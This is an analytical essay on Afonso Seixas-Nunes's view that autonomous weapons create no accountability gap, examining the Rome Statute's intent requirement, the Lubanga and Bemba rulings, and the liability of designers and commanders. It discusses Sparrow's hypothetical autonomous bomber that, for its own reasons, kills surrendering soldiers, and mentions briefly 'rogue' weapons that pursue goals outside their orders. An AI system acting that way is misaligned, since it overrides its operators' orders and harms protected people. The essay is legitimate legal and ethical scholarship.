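# Afonso Seixas-Nunes on individual criminal responsibility and the autonomous weapons accountability gap

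## The alleged gap and the three causes of unlawful harm

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. For about twenty years, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over who is accountable when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Some of them hold that in certain cases nobody could be, because a machine cannot stand trial and the people around it neither intended the harm nor foresaw it. This is the accountability gap, often called the responsibility gap. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, a Portuguese Jesuit priest and associate professor at Boston College Law School, denies that autonomous weapons necessarily create such a gap. He argued this in his doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous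 Weapon Systems* (2019), and in the book that grew out of it, *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cambridge University Press, 2022).

The dispute involves two bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and custom, and binds states as well as soldiers. The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It sets out what a person must have done, and with what state of mind (*mens rea*), to be guilty of a war crime, so an act can breach IHL without making anyone criminally responsible.

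### The claim that nobody answers

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. His examples were civilian: a Mars rover, an office lift, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and a robot dog. He started from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among several courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. Operators can learn from it what the machine will do, so they take responsibility for whatever it does within its specification, and the manufacturer is responsible for the rest.

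A rover that learns upsets this arrangement. Suppose it stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses these to steer until it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly blamed. He added that a system that learns by trial and error while in use is bound to make errors, so a mistake need not mean that somebody built it badly, which has large consequences for weapons.

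The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the argument to war. He imagined an airborne AWS that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. He stipulated that the system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and that it had not made a targeting error. He then considered who could be blamed.

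Sparrow thought it fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took over that risk. The more a system learns from its own experience, the less its makers can predict or control it, and Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left home. Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. They treat an AWS like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow allowed that this comparison may hold as long as "autonomous" means only "hard to predict", but he thought it unfair to punish an officer for the choice of target once the machine really makes that choice itself. He thought punishing the machine would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Since he also held that a war is just only if someone can answer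 for the deaths in it, he concluded that sending such weapons into battle would be unethical.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued from existing law that there is an accountability gap. A crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, and a robot could carry out the act but never have the guilty mind. International courts also try only human beings. An operator would be directly liable only for deploying the weapon with the intention of committing a crime, which would be rare. Commanders can be liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a robot cannot commit a crime. Even where someone did mean harm, operators and programmers could blame each other.

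Human Rights Watch considered suits for damages no more promising. Even in the United States, which the report saw as favourable to plaintiffs, the military is immune from suits over its choice of weapons, combat and acts abroad. Contractors share much of that protection if they build to government specifications and do not deliberately mislead the military. A plaintiff who got past immunity would still have to prove a defect in very complex software, often with no comparable weapon to measure it against. The report called for a ban, but it also conceded that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy, a point that is important to Seixas-Nunes's argument.

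### A weapon and not an agent

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States* (2022), published in the Portuguese journal *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes defines an autonomous weapons system (AWS) as a weapon system that people design and program for a mission, that adapts, and that identifies, selects and engages military targets without human intervention. "Adapts" means that the system gathers new information after activation and uses it to pursue its existing goal. The United States Department of Defense uses a broader definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. Seixas-Nunes thinks that definition creates more problems than it solves. His own leaves some doubt about which weapons it covers. In the article, published in April 2022, he called AWS a reality and pointed to Turkish, Israeli and Russian drones, but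 that July he wrote that AWS did not yet exist.

The reference to a mission is important to Seixas-Nunes's argument. People write the software, fix its structure and choose a specific military operation for it, so in his view an AWS has no aims of its own. In the book's introduction, he divides the software for a mission into three parts, which assess the situation, select the target and manage the situation. All three serve a goal that people set beforehand.

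Some scholars describe AWS as new agents on the battlefield, somewhere between a rifle and a soldier. Seixas-Nunes objects because he thinks this would have an enormous impact on IHL, which separates combatants from the weapons they use. In his chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and 'Autonomy'*, he attributes the idea to a "misappropriation of language". Philosophers and lawyers use "autonomy" for beings who govern themselves, but he argues that for a weapon it should mean only the capacity to carry out tasks without supervision. He also rejects the theory that commanders delegate to an AWS as they might to a human agent. In his view, an AWS is only a weapon, so nobody can pass the blame to it.

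This definition excludes the bomber in Sparrow's story, which has ends and reasons of its own. It does not exclude Matthias's rover, and Seixas-Nunes takes the difficulty seriously. In *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (2022), a post for the publisher's blog, he gives five reasons why blame is hard to place:

- The neural networks in an AWS will take in data that neither the programmer nor the commander has seen.
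- Those data will come in a variety, volume and velocity that no human operator can control.
- When the weapon violates IHL, the intent that international criminal law requires will be missing.
- Neural networks work as black boxes and are, he writes, "unpredictable by definition".
- It is doubtful that an operator can exercise any control after activation.

The missing intent is a consequence of the other four. The black box combines two separate problems, opacity and unpredictability. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs are mostly right. What the network has learned is spread over all those connections, so there is no rule such as "a tanker is a long vehicle with a cylindrical load" for an engineer to look up and correct. Observers can see the inputs and outputs but very little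 of why one leads to the other. This opacity makes it harder to investigate an attack afterwards. Unpredictability is a problem for the people who must decide beforehand because, as Seixas-Nunes explains, nobody can say in advance how the layers will process an input that is new to them. A weapon could have either defect without the other, since an opaque network might be very reliable over the targets it will meet, while a system whose every step an engineer can read might still surprise its users in a crowded street. Unpredictability is the more direct obstacle to criminal guilt, because guilt depends on what people knew when they acted.

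### Malfunctions, accidents and errors

Seixas-Nunes grants all this but still denies the gap. He argues this by sorting violations according to their cause. The chapter on accountability, *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes hardware malfunctions; accidents, which result from human fault; and errors, which result from the system's software alone. Seixas-Nunes uses "accident" for the only kind of violation for which somebody is to blame, whereas most people use it, as Matthias did, when nobody is to blame.

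In a case that illustrates the scheme, an armed force sends a drone to destroy a convoy of fuel trucks, but the drone hits a school bus on the same road.

In one version, a component cracks in flight in a camera that had passed its inspections, and the guidance software receives corrupted images. This is a malfunction, which Seixas-Nunes regards as an old problem because any weapon can suffer a technical failure. He thinks the usual forms of individual accountability do not apply. That answer would change if a technician had signed off a part that was due for replacement, because the crack would then result from faulty maintenance and the strike would be an accident.

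In another version the hardware works perfectly, but a designer knew from trials that the software confused buses with tankers in low sun, and shipped it without fixing the flaw or warning about it. That too is an accident, and Seixas-Nunes wants designers, programmers, technicians and commanders to bear a higher level of criminal responsibility in such cases than they do now. He proposes adding to the Rome Statute *dolus eventualis*, a form of guilt that covers people who foresee a crime as possible and go ahead anyway. If the designer had disclosed the flaw, Sparrow's point about warnings would apply, and attention would shift to whoever sent the drone out in the evening.

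Now suppose nothing broke and nobody knew of a flaw. The network had passed its tests, but on the day of the attack it classified the bus as a tanker. The bus had a water tank strapped to its roof and was driving between two fuel trucks through dust, a scene unlike anything in the training data. This is an error, which Seixas-Nunes describes as a case in which the system, by misinterpreting data or for some other reason, subverts the mission it was given. He calls errors the true novelty of autonomous weapons. The deploying state, rather than any individual, is responsible for them under the rules on state responsibility, which are not criminal. He therefore sees "no reason to posit a 'responsibility gap'".

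That conclusion depends on what counts as accountability. Human Rights Watch had already granted that the state could be held accountable. It objected that no person would be, because in its view only personal accountability deters the next offender and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty punished. Both sides agree that nobody can go to prison for the bus strike in the dust. If the gap means that no person is responsible for what would be a war crime if a human committed it, then every error is part of the gap, and Seixas-Nunes has shown who is accountable instead. On that definition, the important quantity is the number of errors.

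### Errors and the decision to field the weapon

Seixas-Nunes writes in the book's introduction that an error has "no link whatsoever with human behaviour". As a claim about causes, this is false, because people chose the drone's training data, judged the tests sufficient and picked the road. It is also odd given his insistence that an AWS is a weapon which human beings design, program and send on a mission. The statement makes sense as a claim about fault, meaning that many people contributed to the strike but none of them did anything blameworthy. But then "error" means whatever is left when an investigator has looked for human fault and found none, so which cases count as errors depends on the standard of fault.

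One could set that standard so high that nothing counts as an error. Everyone who fields a neural network knows that it will sometimes fail on unfamiliar scenes, and Seixas-Nunes calls such networks unpredictable by definition. Carrie McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019) reports two arguments of this kind. Charles Dunlap holds that deploying a weapon one expects to attack unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. Tim McFarland argues that an attack is already illegal if nobody was in a position to take the precautions needed to ensure that only lawful targets are hit, and that anyone who did take them had control over the weapon. On either view, a human decision led to the bus strike and somebody can answer for it.

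McDougall, who represented Australia in negotiations over amendments to the Rome Statute, is not persuaded. She thinks a state could test an AWS extensively, set careful limits on its use, field it lawfully, and still see it kill civilians in a way nobody predicted, because no software test is exhaustive. She cites a network from research by Stanford and Google that was meant to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but developed ways around the task that nobody had programmed. She also does not believe that IHL demands perfection, since human soldiers misidentify people too. She would tolerate a machine's mistakes only in the kinds of cases where humans also struggle.

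She seems right that some errors would survive any reasonable standard, but her condition is stricter than it looks. A pilot might well mistake a bus for a tanker in thick dust, but hardly in clear daylight at close range. If trials had shown that the network made the daylight mistake, fielding it would fail her test, and the strike would belong among the accidents. Knowing that networks in general go wrong is different from knowing that this network goes wrong in conditions like these. Treating the general knowledge as fault would amount to a ban on the weapons, which Seixas-Nunes does not want. His *Nação e Defesa* article points towards treating the specific knowledge as fault, since he argues there that people who foresee that a system may commit a violation and deploy it anyway should be liable. He leaves open how definite the foresight has to be.

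People also learn about a weapon's faults over time. McDougall considers an unintentional programming fault that makes a weapon attack indiscriminately. If the fault comes to light and the weapon stays in use, she thinks the person who decided to continue would probably have the state of mind required for the war crimes of attacking civilians and wilful killing. So hitting the first bus may be an error, but it is very hard to call it an error when a second is hit in the same conditions a week after the first report reached headquarters. Because the scheme depends on what people knew, a force that never investigates its strikes would keep more of them in the category of errors, which is an uncomfortable result. Errors are likely to be most common when a weapon is new, or when a commander uses it somewhere its testers never tried. In the second case, the choice of place is itself a human decision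 that an investigator should examine.

McDougall objects to the gap argument for a different reason. She accepts that there can be a gap in accountability, by which she means only the criminal responsibility of individuals, but denies that it shows whether the weapons should be banned. A frightened or exhausted soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake usually commits no war crime either, because the crime requires intent. She points out that the gap argument would therefore require banning human soldiers too. This is a good reply to those who treat every unpunished death as a problem unique to machines. It is weaker against Sparrow, who accepted that wartime accidents may leave nobody to blame but objected to weapons that typically have this result.

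Reclassifying a strike from an error to an accident is not enough to convict anyone. A designer who ships software with a known weakness is at fault in the ordinary sense, but may have sincerely hoped that the weakness would never show. The Rome Statute ordinarily requires intent and knowledge, and on McDougall's reading of the court's case law, knowing that a death is merely possible satisfies neither requirement.

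## Designers, programmers and manufacturers: the proposal to lower the intent requirement

The requirement of intent and knowledge comes from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, and it covers every crime that the International Criminal Court can try unless another provision sets a different standard. Judges do not apply this test to a crime as a whole. They separate its conduct, consequences and circumstances, and examine the accused's state of mind about each:

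- The accused must have meant to engage in the conduct.
- If the crime includes a consequence, such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- If the crime includes a circumstance, such as the victims being civilians, the accused must have been aware that it existed.

In the school bus case, the obvious charge against the designer who knew of the low-sun flaw is the war crime of attacking civilians. Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2022), explains that under the Rome Statute the conduct required for this crime is directing an attack at civilians, while Additional Protocol I also requires death or serious injury. The designer meant to ship the software, but an officer launched the drone, perhaps months later. The designer also could not have been aware that the people on the road were civilians,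 because no bus was on the road when the software shipped.

A prosecutor might try to get round this by treating the attack as a consequence of releasing the software. Bo cites the criminal lawyer Albin Eser for this reading. The designer would then be guilty only if aware that a strike on a bus *would* happen. If the flaw appeared in one of every 200 trials in low sun, the designer foresaw a strike on a bus only as a possibility for any single mission, which is not enough for guilt.

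### The argument for an amendment

In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes argues that Article 30 therefore leaves some of the most important people beyond criminal responsibility. Designers and programmers determine much of an AWS's behaviour before anyone launches it. They also have to encode the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may fight. This is difficult because machine-learning models need precise labels and legal terms are vague. He cites two civilian scandals, over the British Post Office's Horizon system and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, as warnings about badly designed software. He thinks it unrealistic to expect commanders to master neural networks, so they will need technical staff to tell them what the weapon can do.

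He finds a matching duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. He would extend this duty to everyone who designs or programs an AWS for a specific mission. His amendment is meant to cover people who breach it knowing that a war crime may follow. He argues that leaving *dolus eventualis* out of the Statute would amount to "a decriminalisation of IHL".

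His chapter *Scapegoats!* (Seixas-Nunes, 2024) develops the duty further. Article 57 also requires "constant care" for civilians during military operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert handbook on the law of cyber operations, interprets this as a duty that never lapses for anyone involved in planning or carrying out an operation. Seixas-Nunes applies the same reading to AWS. If a commander asks a programmer to prepare a system for a mission, and the programmer foresees a possible violation of IHL and is willing to take that risk, the programmer breaches the duty. If the violation then happens, Seixas-Nunes thinks the programmer should be criminally liable. The scapegoats of the title are commanders blamed for results they could not foresee and machines blamed for human failures.

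He supports this with a ruling of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which settled claims between the two countries after their war of 1998–2000. The ruling concerned an air raid in which inexperienced Eritrean programmers and pilots might have loaded the same inaccurate targeting data into two aircraft's computers. The Commission applied Article 57 and its standard of feasible precautions. Seixas-Nunes describes the weapons as AWS, which cannot be right because the aircraft had pilots. The case shows that programming can be part of the precautions the law requires, but the Commission was judging a state and had no power to convict a programmer. He also concedes in the chapter that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime. A court can use the duty of constant care to decide what a programmer should have done, but a conviction still depends on the mental element.

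### What the judges decided

For that mental element, Seixas-Nunes relies on the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the Court tried for recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. In January 2007, the pre-trial chamber deciding whether the evidence justified a trial held that Article 30 covers *dolus eventualis*, as Badar (2009) recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. Under the chamber's version of this concept, if the accused knew of a substantial risk and acted anyway, judges could infer that the accused accepted the result. If the risk was low, the accused had to have accepted the result clearly or expressly.

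This reading did not last. In 2008, the pre-trial judges in the case of another militia leader, Germain Katanga, refrained from relying on it. A different pre-trial chamber then rejected it outright in the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). The suspect was Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops allegedly murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The judges relied mainly on the Statute's wording. They read a consequence that "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as one that follows with "virtual certainty", barring something unforeseen. They reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include mere possibility.

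The judges then checked the drafting history. A proposal from 1996 contained the present wording on consequences, along with a separate paragraph on recklessness and a note that negotiators should consider recklessness and *dolus eventualis* further. *Dolus eventualis* disappeared from later drafts, and at the Rome conference negotiators deleted the paragraph on recklessness. The judges also cited the rule that courts must interpret definitions of crimes strictly, and warned against widening Article 30 merely to catch more offenders. The standard made a difference in the case, because they found that Bemba lacked the intent needed to be a co-perpetrator.

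Seixas-Nunes's 2022 article describes both rulings and says after each, in almost the same words, that the Trial Chamber and the Appeals Chamber in *Lubanga* later embraced that ruling. They cannot have embraced both, and the judgments show that they followed *Bemba*. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), the trial judges expressly accepted the *Bemba* approach and held that the words "will occur" exclude *dolus eventualis*. A majority then discussed intent in terms of risk, but added that a low risk "will not be sufficient". In December 2014 the court's Appeals Chamber confirmed that "will occur" refers to events that are virtually certain. The *Katanga* trial judges had taken the same position in March of that year. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Zamani cites their judgment as reaffirming that Article 30 excludes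 both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*.

Seixas-Nunes nevertheless wrote in a July 2022 blog post that *Lubanga* had "opened the door" to *dolus eventualis*, and he repeated the point in *Scapegoats!*. The pre-trial judges had accepted *dolus eventualis*, but the trial judges rejected it in the same case ten years before the post appeared. This mistake does not defeat his proposal. Article 30 would not need amending if it already covered *dolus eventualis*, so the later judgments make an amendment more necessary. They do, however, rule out the easier route of relying on *Lubanga* to prosecute programmers.

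Badar reports that the criminal lawyer Kai Ambos responded to the *Bemba* decision by pointing out that *dolus eventualis* has several definitions. Ambos thinks the ones that require awareness or certainty about the consequence might fit within Article 30. But a definition that requires certainty would not help convict a designer who saw the consequence only as a possibility.

The existing test might cover more cases than Seixas-Nunes assumes when a weapon is used many times. If drones with the low-sun flaw encounter buses in those conditions 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The *Bemba* and *Lubanga* judges looked at whether crimes of a certain kind were virtually certain to result from a plan, and the accused did not have to know who the victims would be. A prosecutor could argue that a designer who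 knew both the failure rate and the scale of use was practically certain that some bus would be hit. Its weakness is that the same argument would cover people who make ordinary bombs with a known rate of guidance failures. Judges would probably resist it by holding that such people do not direct attacks at civilians.

### Which designers the amendment would catch

How much the amendment would achieve depends on what *dolus eventualis* means, and Seixas-Nunes is not consistent about this. In the 2022 article he wants designers and programmers to answer for harm caused by "lack of due care" in assessing risks. That phrase describes negligence, which does not require foresight, whereas *dolus eventualis* requires both foresight and acceptance of the result. The table applies the different standards to the designer of the bus-striking drone. It covers only the mental element, so a prosecutor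 would also have to prove the rest of the crime.

| What the designer thought | Legal name | Enough under Article 30 today? | Enough if the Statute included *dolus eventualis*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drone to hit buses | *Dolus directus*, first degree | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain that it would hit one | *Dolus directus*, second degree | Yes | Yes |
| Thought it might hit one, and accepted that | *Dolus eventualis* | No | Yes |
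| Thought it might hit one, took an unjustified risk, but trusted that it would not happen | Recklessness | No | Disputed |
| Never noticed the flaw, though a careful designer would have | Negligence | No | No |

*Scapegoats!* clears up part of the confusion, because Seixas-Nunes expressly rejects negligence as the standard there. He does so because Article 30 excludes it, but on the Court's settled reading Article 30 also excludes *dolus eventualis*. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom he discusses, gives a better reason: if negligence were enough, and commanders were indirectly liable for it, "every commander would be a war criminal". Yet he ends the chapter by asking whether failing to acknowledge a substantial risk should be as blameworthy as deciding to commit a crime. Someone who fails to acknowledge a risk may never have noticed it, so this standard would again include negligence.

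The boundary with recklessness matters more in practice. Seixas-Nunes would punish anyone who is aware of a substantial risk and disregards it, which is close to the usual definition of recklessness. The *Bemba* judges noted that lawyers generally treat the two concepts as equivalent, but the first *Lubanga* judges required the person to accept the harmful result. Under their test, a designer who knew of a flaw that appeared once in 200 trials would probably count as taking a low risk, and would be guilty only after clearly accepting the result, perhaps in an email saying that hitting an occasional bus was acceptable. A designer who sincerely hoped the flaw would cause no harm would be acquitted. Technical staff probably have that hope far more often than they accept that children will die, so an amendment that copied the *Lubanga* formula might lead to very few convictions among them.

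Bo agrees with Seixas-Nunes about the stakes. She thinks deliberate sabotage is much less likely than unintended harm, and negligence cannot support a war crimes conviction for unintended harm. If recklessness and *dolus eventualis* are excluded too, programmers will avoid conviction in most of the expected cases. Zamani cites Bo's work as showing that the strict reading of Article 30 entrenches the responsibility gap even when people could foresee the harm.

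### Many hands, and work done before a war

Even a lower standard would require proof of what a particular person foresaw. Suppose a tester recorded the low-sun failures, a contractor labelled the images, an engineer adjusted the network without reading the test report, and a manager approved the release after seeing only an average score. Together they knew enough to foresee the strike on the bus, but perhaps none of them knew enough alone. A criminal court cannot convict one of them by combining what all of them knew. Bo admits that the word "programmer" simplifies a process with many participants, and Zamani warns that having so many participants dilutes responsibility.

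Bo would assign responsibility according to each person's job. Programmers would be responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee and that it was their job to prevent. A badly designed algorithm might meet that test, but a data-labelling mistake by an outside firm usually would not, nor would an enemy's unforeseeable interference with the sensors. This is a sensible way to establish who caused the harm, and test reports and bug trackers may be better evidence of foresight than prosecutors usually have against a soldier. But it does not change the mental element that the crime requires.

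A lower standard also does not guarantee that prosecutors will charge anyone other than the person nearest to the harm. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Bo recounts, American safety investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors dropped the investigation into Uber in 2019 and later charged the driver with a crime of negligence, which is a lower standard than the one Seixas-Nunes proposes.

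Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but a designer may have finished work years before the war began. Bo replies that some programmers will write or update software during the conflict, and that programmers' control lasts as long as their decisions shape what the weapon does. The first point is convincing, but the second is more doubtful, because having a lasting effect on a weapon is different from acting in connection with a war that had not yet begun.

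Seixas-Nunes relies on the fact that people program an AWS for a specific mission. This reasoning applies well to a technician who loads the mission software the night before an attack on a fuel convoy. It applies less well to the engineer who trained the vision system in peacetime, although that engineer is more likely to have known about the low sun. His arguments about constant care, and his suggestion that programmers may be *de facto* commanders, also fit the technician best.

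### Getting the amendment through

Seixas-Nunes ends his 2022 article by doubting whether states would ever agree to the change. He does not specify which provision they should amend. Article 30 is a general rule, so adding *dolus eventualis* there would lower the default standard for every defendant, including those who have nothing to do with AWS. Seven-eighths of the Court's member states would have to ratify such an amendment before it took effect. But the crime of attacking civilians has its own requirement that the accused act "intentionally", and Seixas-Nunes notes that lawyers disagree about whether this means the same as the intent in Article 30. If it does not, amending Article 30 alone could leave the standard for that crime unchanged.

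States could instead write a lower standard into the war crimes that matter most for AWS. The Statute already allows exceptions. Under the Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which guides judges in applying the definitions, they can convict a recruiter of child soldiers who merely "should have known" the children's ages. But an amendment to the list of war crimes binds only the member states that accept it, and many of the countries that Seixas-Nunes names as developing autonomous weapons technology or opposing early regulation, including the United States, Russia, Israel, India and Turkey, are not members.

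A new standard also could not apply to earlier conduct. If a designer shipped the drone's software one year, the amendment took effect the next, and the drone hit the bus the year after, the designer could argue strongly that the old law applied. A later decision to keep supplying the software despite new reports of failures would be new conduct, but the first generation of designers would be largely safe from liability under the new standard.

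National courts might be able to act sooner. Seixas-Nunes points out that the deploying state is free to prosecute designers and programmers itself, and that the Court would step in only if the state were unwilling or genuinely unable. Domestic law can also be broader. Bo notes that in Germany, willingly taking the risk of causing death is enough for manslaughter, and that the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks under Additional Protocol I. A government that wanted to hold its programmers to a higher standard could therefore change its own law without waiting for other states, though it would then have to prosecute people who had been working for its own armed forces.

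### Companies and their executives

A manufacturing company cannot be tried at the International Criminal Court, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons. Seixas-Nunes wants to treat designers, programmers, manufacturers and technicians as part of the military, since they help to prepare weapons for particular missions. He admits that this description hardly fits a large private company that sells to several states, but denies that its employees are therefore excused. As an example of accountability, he cites the CIA's response after bad data caused a target to be misidentified during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The agency dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. These were disciplinary measures, so the example shows that an organisation can trace a mistake to individuals, but not that anyone will prosecute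 them.

Executives can be prosecuted, but only for what they personally did and knew. A director who orders engineers to make a drone target civilians is as guilty as anyone else who plans such an attack. If the director reads the report on the low-sun failures and approves the sale anyway, Article 30's intent requirement is the same obstacle to conviction as it is for the designer.

Prosecutors might instead accuse an executive of helping the armed force to commit a crime. Scholars have compared this situation to that of the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas that the Nazis used in extermination camps. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that the comparison fits software developers, because the Yugoslavia tribunal required assistance specifically directed at a particular crime. The Rome Statute also requires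 the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A company that sells a drone for attacks on fuel convoys does not have that purpose, even if its managers know that the drone sometimes makes mistakes.

Winter turns instead to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the same tribunal developed for people who pursue a common criminal purpose. In its broadest form, it can make group members liable for further crimes that they foresaw as a likely result of their plan and willingly risked. The doctrine could apply to developers who knowingly join a criminal campaign, but it seems unlikely to cover a team that believed it was building a lawful weapon.

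Civil liability could cover some cases that criminal law does not. A civil court can order a company to pay, can often base liability on ordinary negligence, and does not have to find one employee who knew everything. A careless manufacturer whose staff never noticed the low-sun flaw could therefore be held liable. But Seixas-Nunes acknowledges that manufacturers and programmers are already difficult to hold to account in domestic courts, and the immunities that Human Rights Watch described would block many claims. Crootof would use tort law, which compensates people for harm, to make the state pay for serious violations by its AWS. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company, and the state could try to recover the money from the manufacturer if its contract allowed this.

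## Commanders and operators: what the Rome Statute can reach

The officer who sends an autonomous weapon system on a mission is easier to connect with a war crime than the engineer who trained it in peacetime, because the officer acts during the conflict and chooses the time and place. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court could charge that officer in two ways. Direct liability covers people who commit or order a crime. Command responsibility, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, covers superiors who fail to stop or report crimes by their forces. This second route requires less fault on the superior's part, but someone under the superior's control must have committed a crime.

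### Launching the weapon

Direct liability is simple when someone intends harm. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that commanders are guilty as perpetrators if they launch an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, or know that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events. Their paper is about cyber weapons, but the same rule applies to drones. Seixas-Nunes notes that a person who orders a crime must likewise intend it and know that it will follow from the order. An officer who gives a drone the coordinates of a school full of children therefore commits a war crime, and so does a superior who knowingly ordered it.

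The strike on the school bus is harder because no person selected the bus. A defence lawyer could argue that the officer only launched the drone, which then carried out the attack. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, rejects this argument by separating the act from its circumstances. The Court's *Elements of Crimes* lists "the perpetrator directed an attack" as one element and the civilian status of the target as another, so "directed" cannot mean "aimed at civilians". In her view, whoever uses an AWS for a military attack performs the act, even if the algorithm identifies and engages the target. A system failure does not change this, just as a faulty shell that lands on a house is still part of the gunner's attack. She adds that "directing" seems to cover every step in deciding on an attack, so it would also cover a commander's approval of the mission.

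Gaeta also considers a theory on which any physical movement by a machine counts as an act, whether or not anyone willed it. She thinks this matters only in theory, because courts focus on the user. She cites an American court's conviction of a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. The driver still had a duty to watch the road, so the case is a better guide to supervised weapons than to a drone out of contact. But her reading of the *Elements of Crimes* does not depend on supervision.

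If Gaeta is right, the mental element becomes the main obstacle. The officer who launched the drone believed that it would attack fuel trucks, and the Rome Statute requires awareness that the target is civilian. The outcome could change if the drone displays its chosen target before it strikes. An operator who sees a school bus on the screen and has time to abort, but lets the attack continue, knows what the target is. A prosecutor could argue that the operator is still directing the attack at that moment. The case against the operator would fail if the target appeared for only a fraction of a second or among more data than anyone could follow.

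In an international armed conflict, it is a crime to attack a military target knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage, even if the attacker does not intend to attack civilians. This charge might cover an officer who sends the drone after a single tanker parked between crowded buses, but not one who expects the road to be free of civilians.

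### Applying Article 28 to a weapon

The modern doctrine of command responsibility grew out of the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. As Zamani recounts, the tribunal held him liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. The *Bemba* case shows why the doctrine is useful to prosecutors. Judges found that Bemba lacked the intent of a co-perpetrator but still sent him to trial as a commander. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018.

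For a military commander, Article 28 has four main conditions:

- The commander had effective control over the forces concerned.
- Those forces committed a crime, or were about to, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew this or should have known it.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

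Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the doctrine of command responsibility concerns relations between people, but would extend it to autonomous weapons by analogy. Soldiers make decisions within limits that a commander sets, and in their view autonomous weapons do the same. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) rejects the analogy.

Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with Spadaro first about control, which means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the authorities. The *Bemba* trial judges listed ten signs of it. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these fit a weapon, since a commander can instruct, monitor, replace and withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon they have. Other signs on the list, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people.

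The analogy is also weakest in the cases where prosecutors would most need it. Buchan and Tsagourias turn to Article 28 because direct liability fails when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, but control is doubtful in those conditions too. Their own example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Its operators could not communicate with it once it was inside, because the facility had no internet connection. Buchan and Tsagourias would let courts decide case by case how much control remained. They exclude "rogue" weapons, which pursue goals outside their orders, but not weapons that carry out an order while processing information in an unexpected way. Seixas-Nunes describes an error as a system subverting its mission, which sounds like a rogue weapon. Yet the drone that mistook the bus for a tanker was still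 looking for tankers, so Buchan and Tsagourias would probably treat it as under command.

The requirement of a crime is a bigger obstacle, because a drone has no state of mind and so cannot commit a crime that requires intent. According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the outward act is enough. They compare the drone to a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but whose superior is still liable for failing to prevent the killing. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Gaeta's analysis further weakens the comparison, because if the attack is the act of the person using the weapon, the drone has not performed even the outward act. A commander who launched the drone alone would then have no subordinate's act to answer for.

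Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the view, which the Yugoslavia tribunal took in the *Halilović* case, that commanders answer for neglecting their own duty rather than for their subordinates' crimes. Their case would be better if Article 28 took this view. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes, and even the *Halilović* judges were discussing crimes that subordinates had committed.

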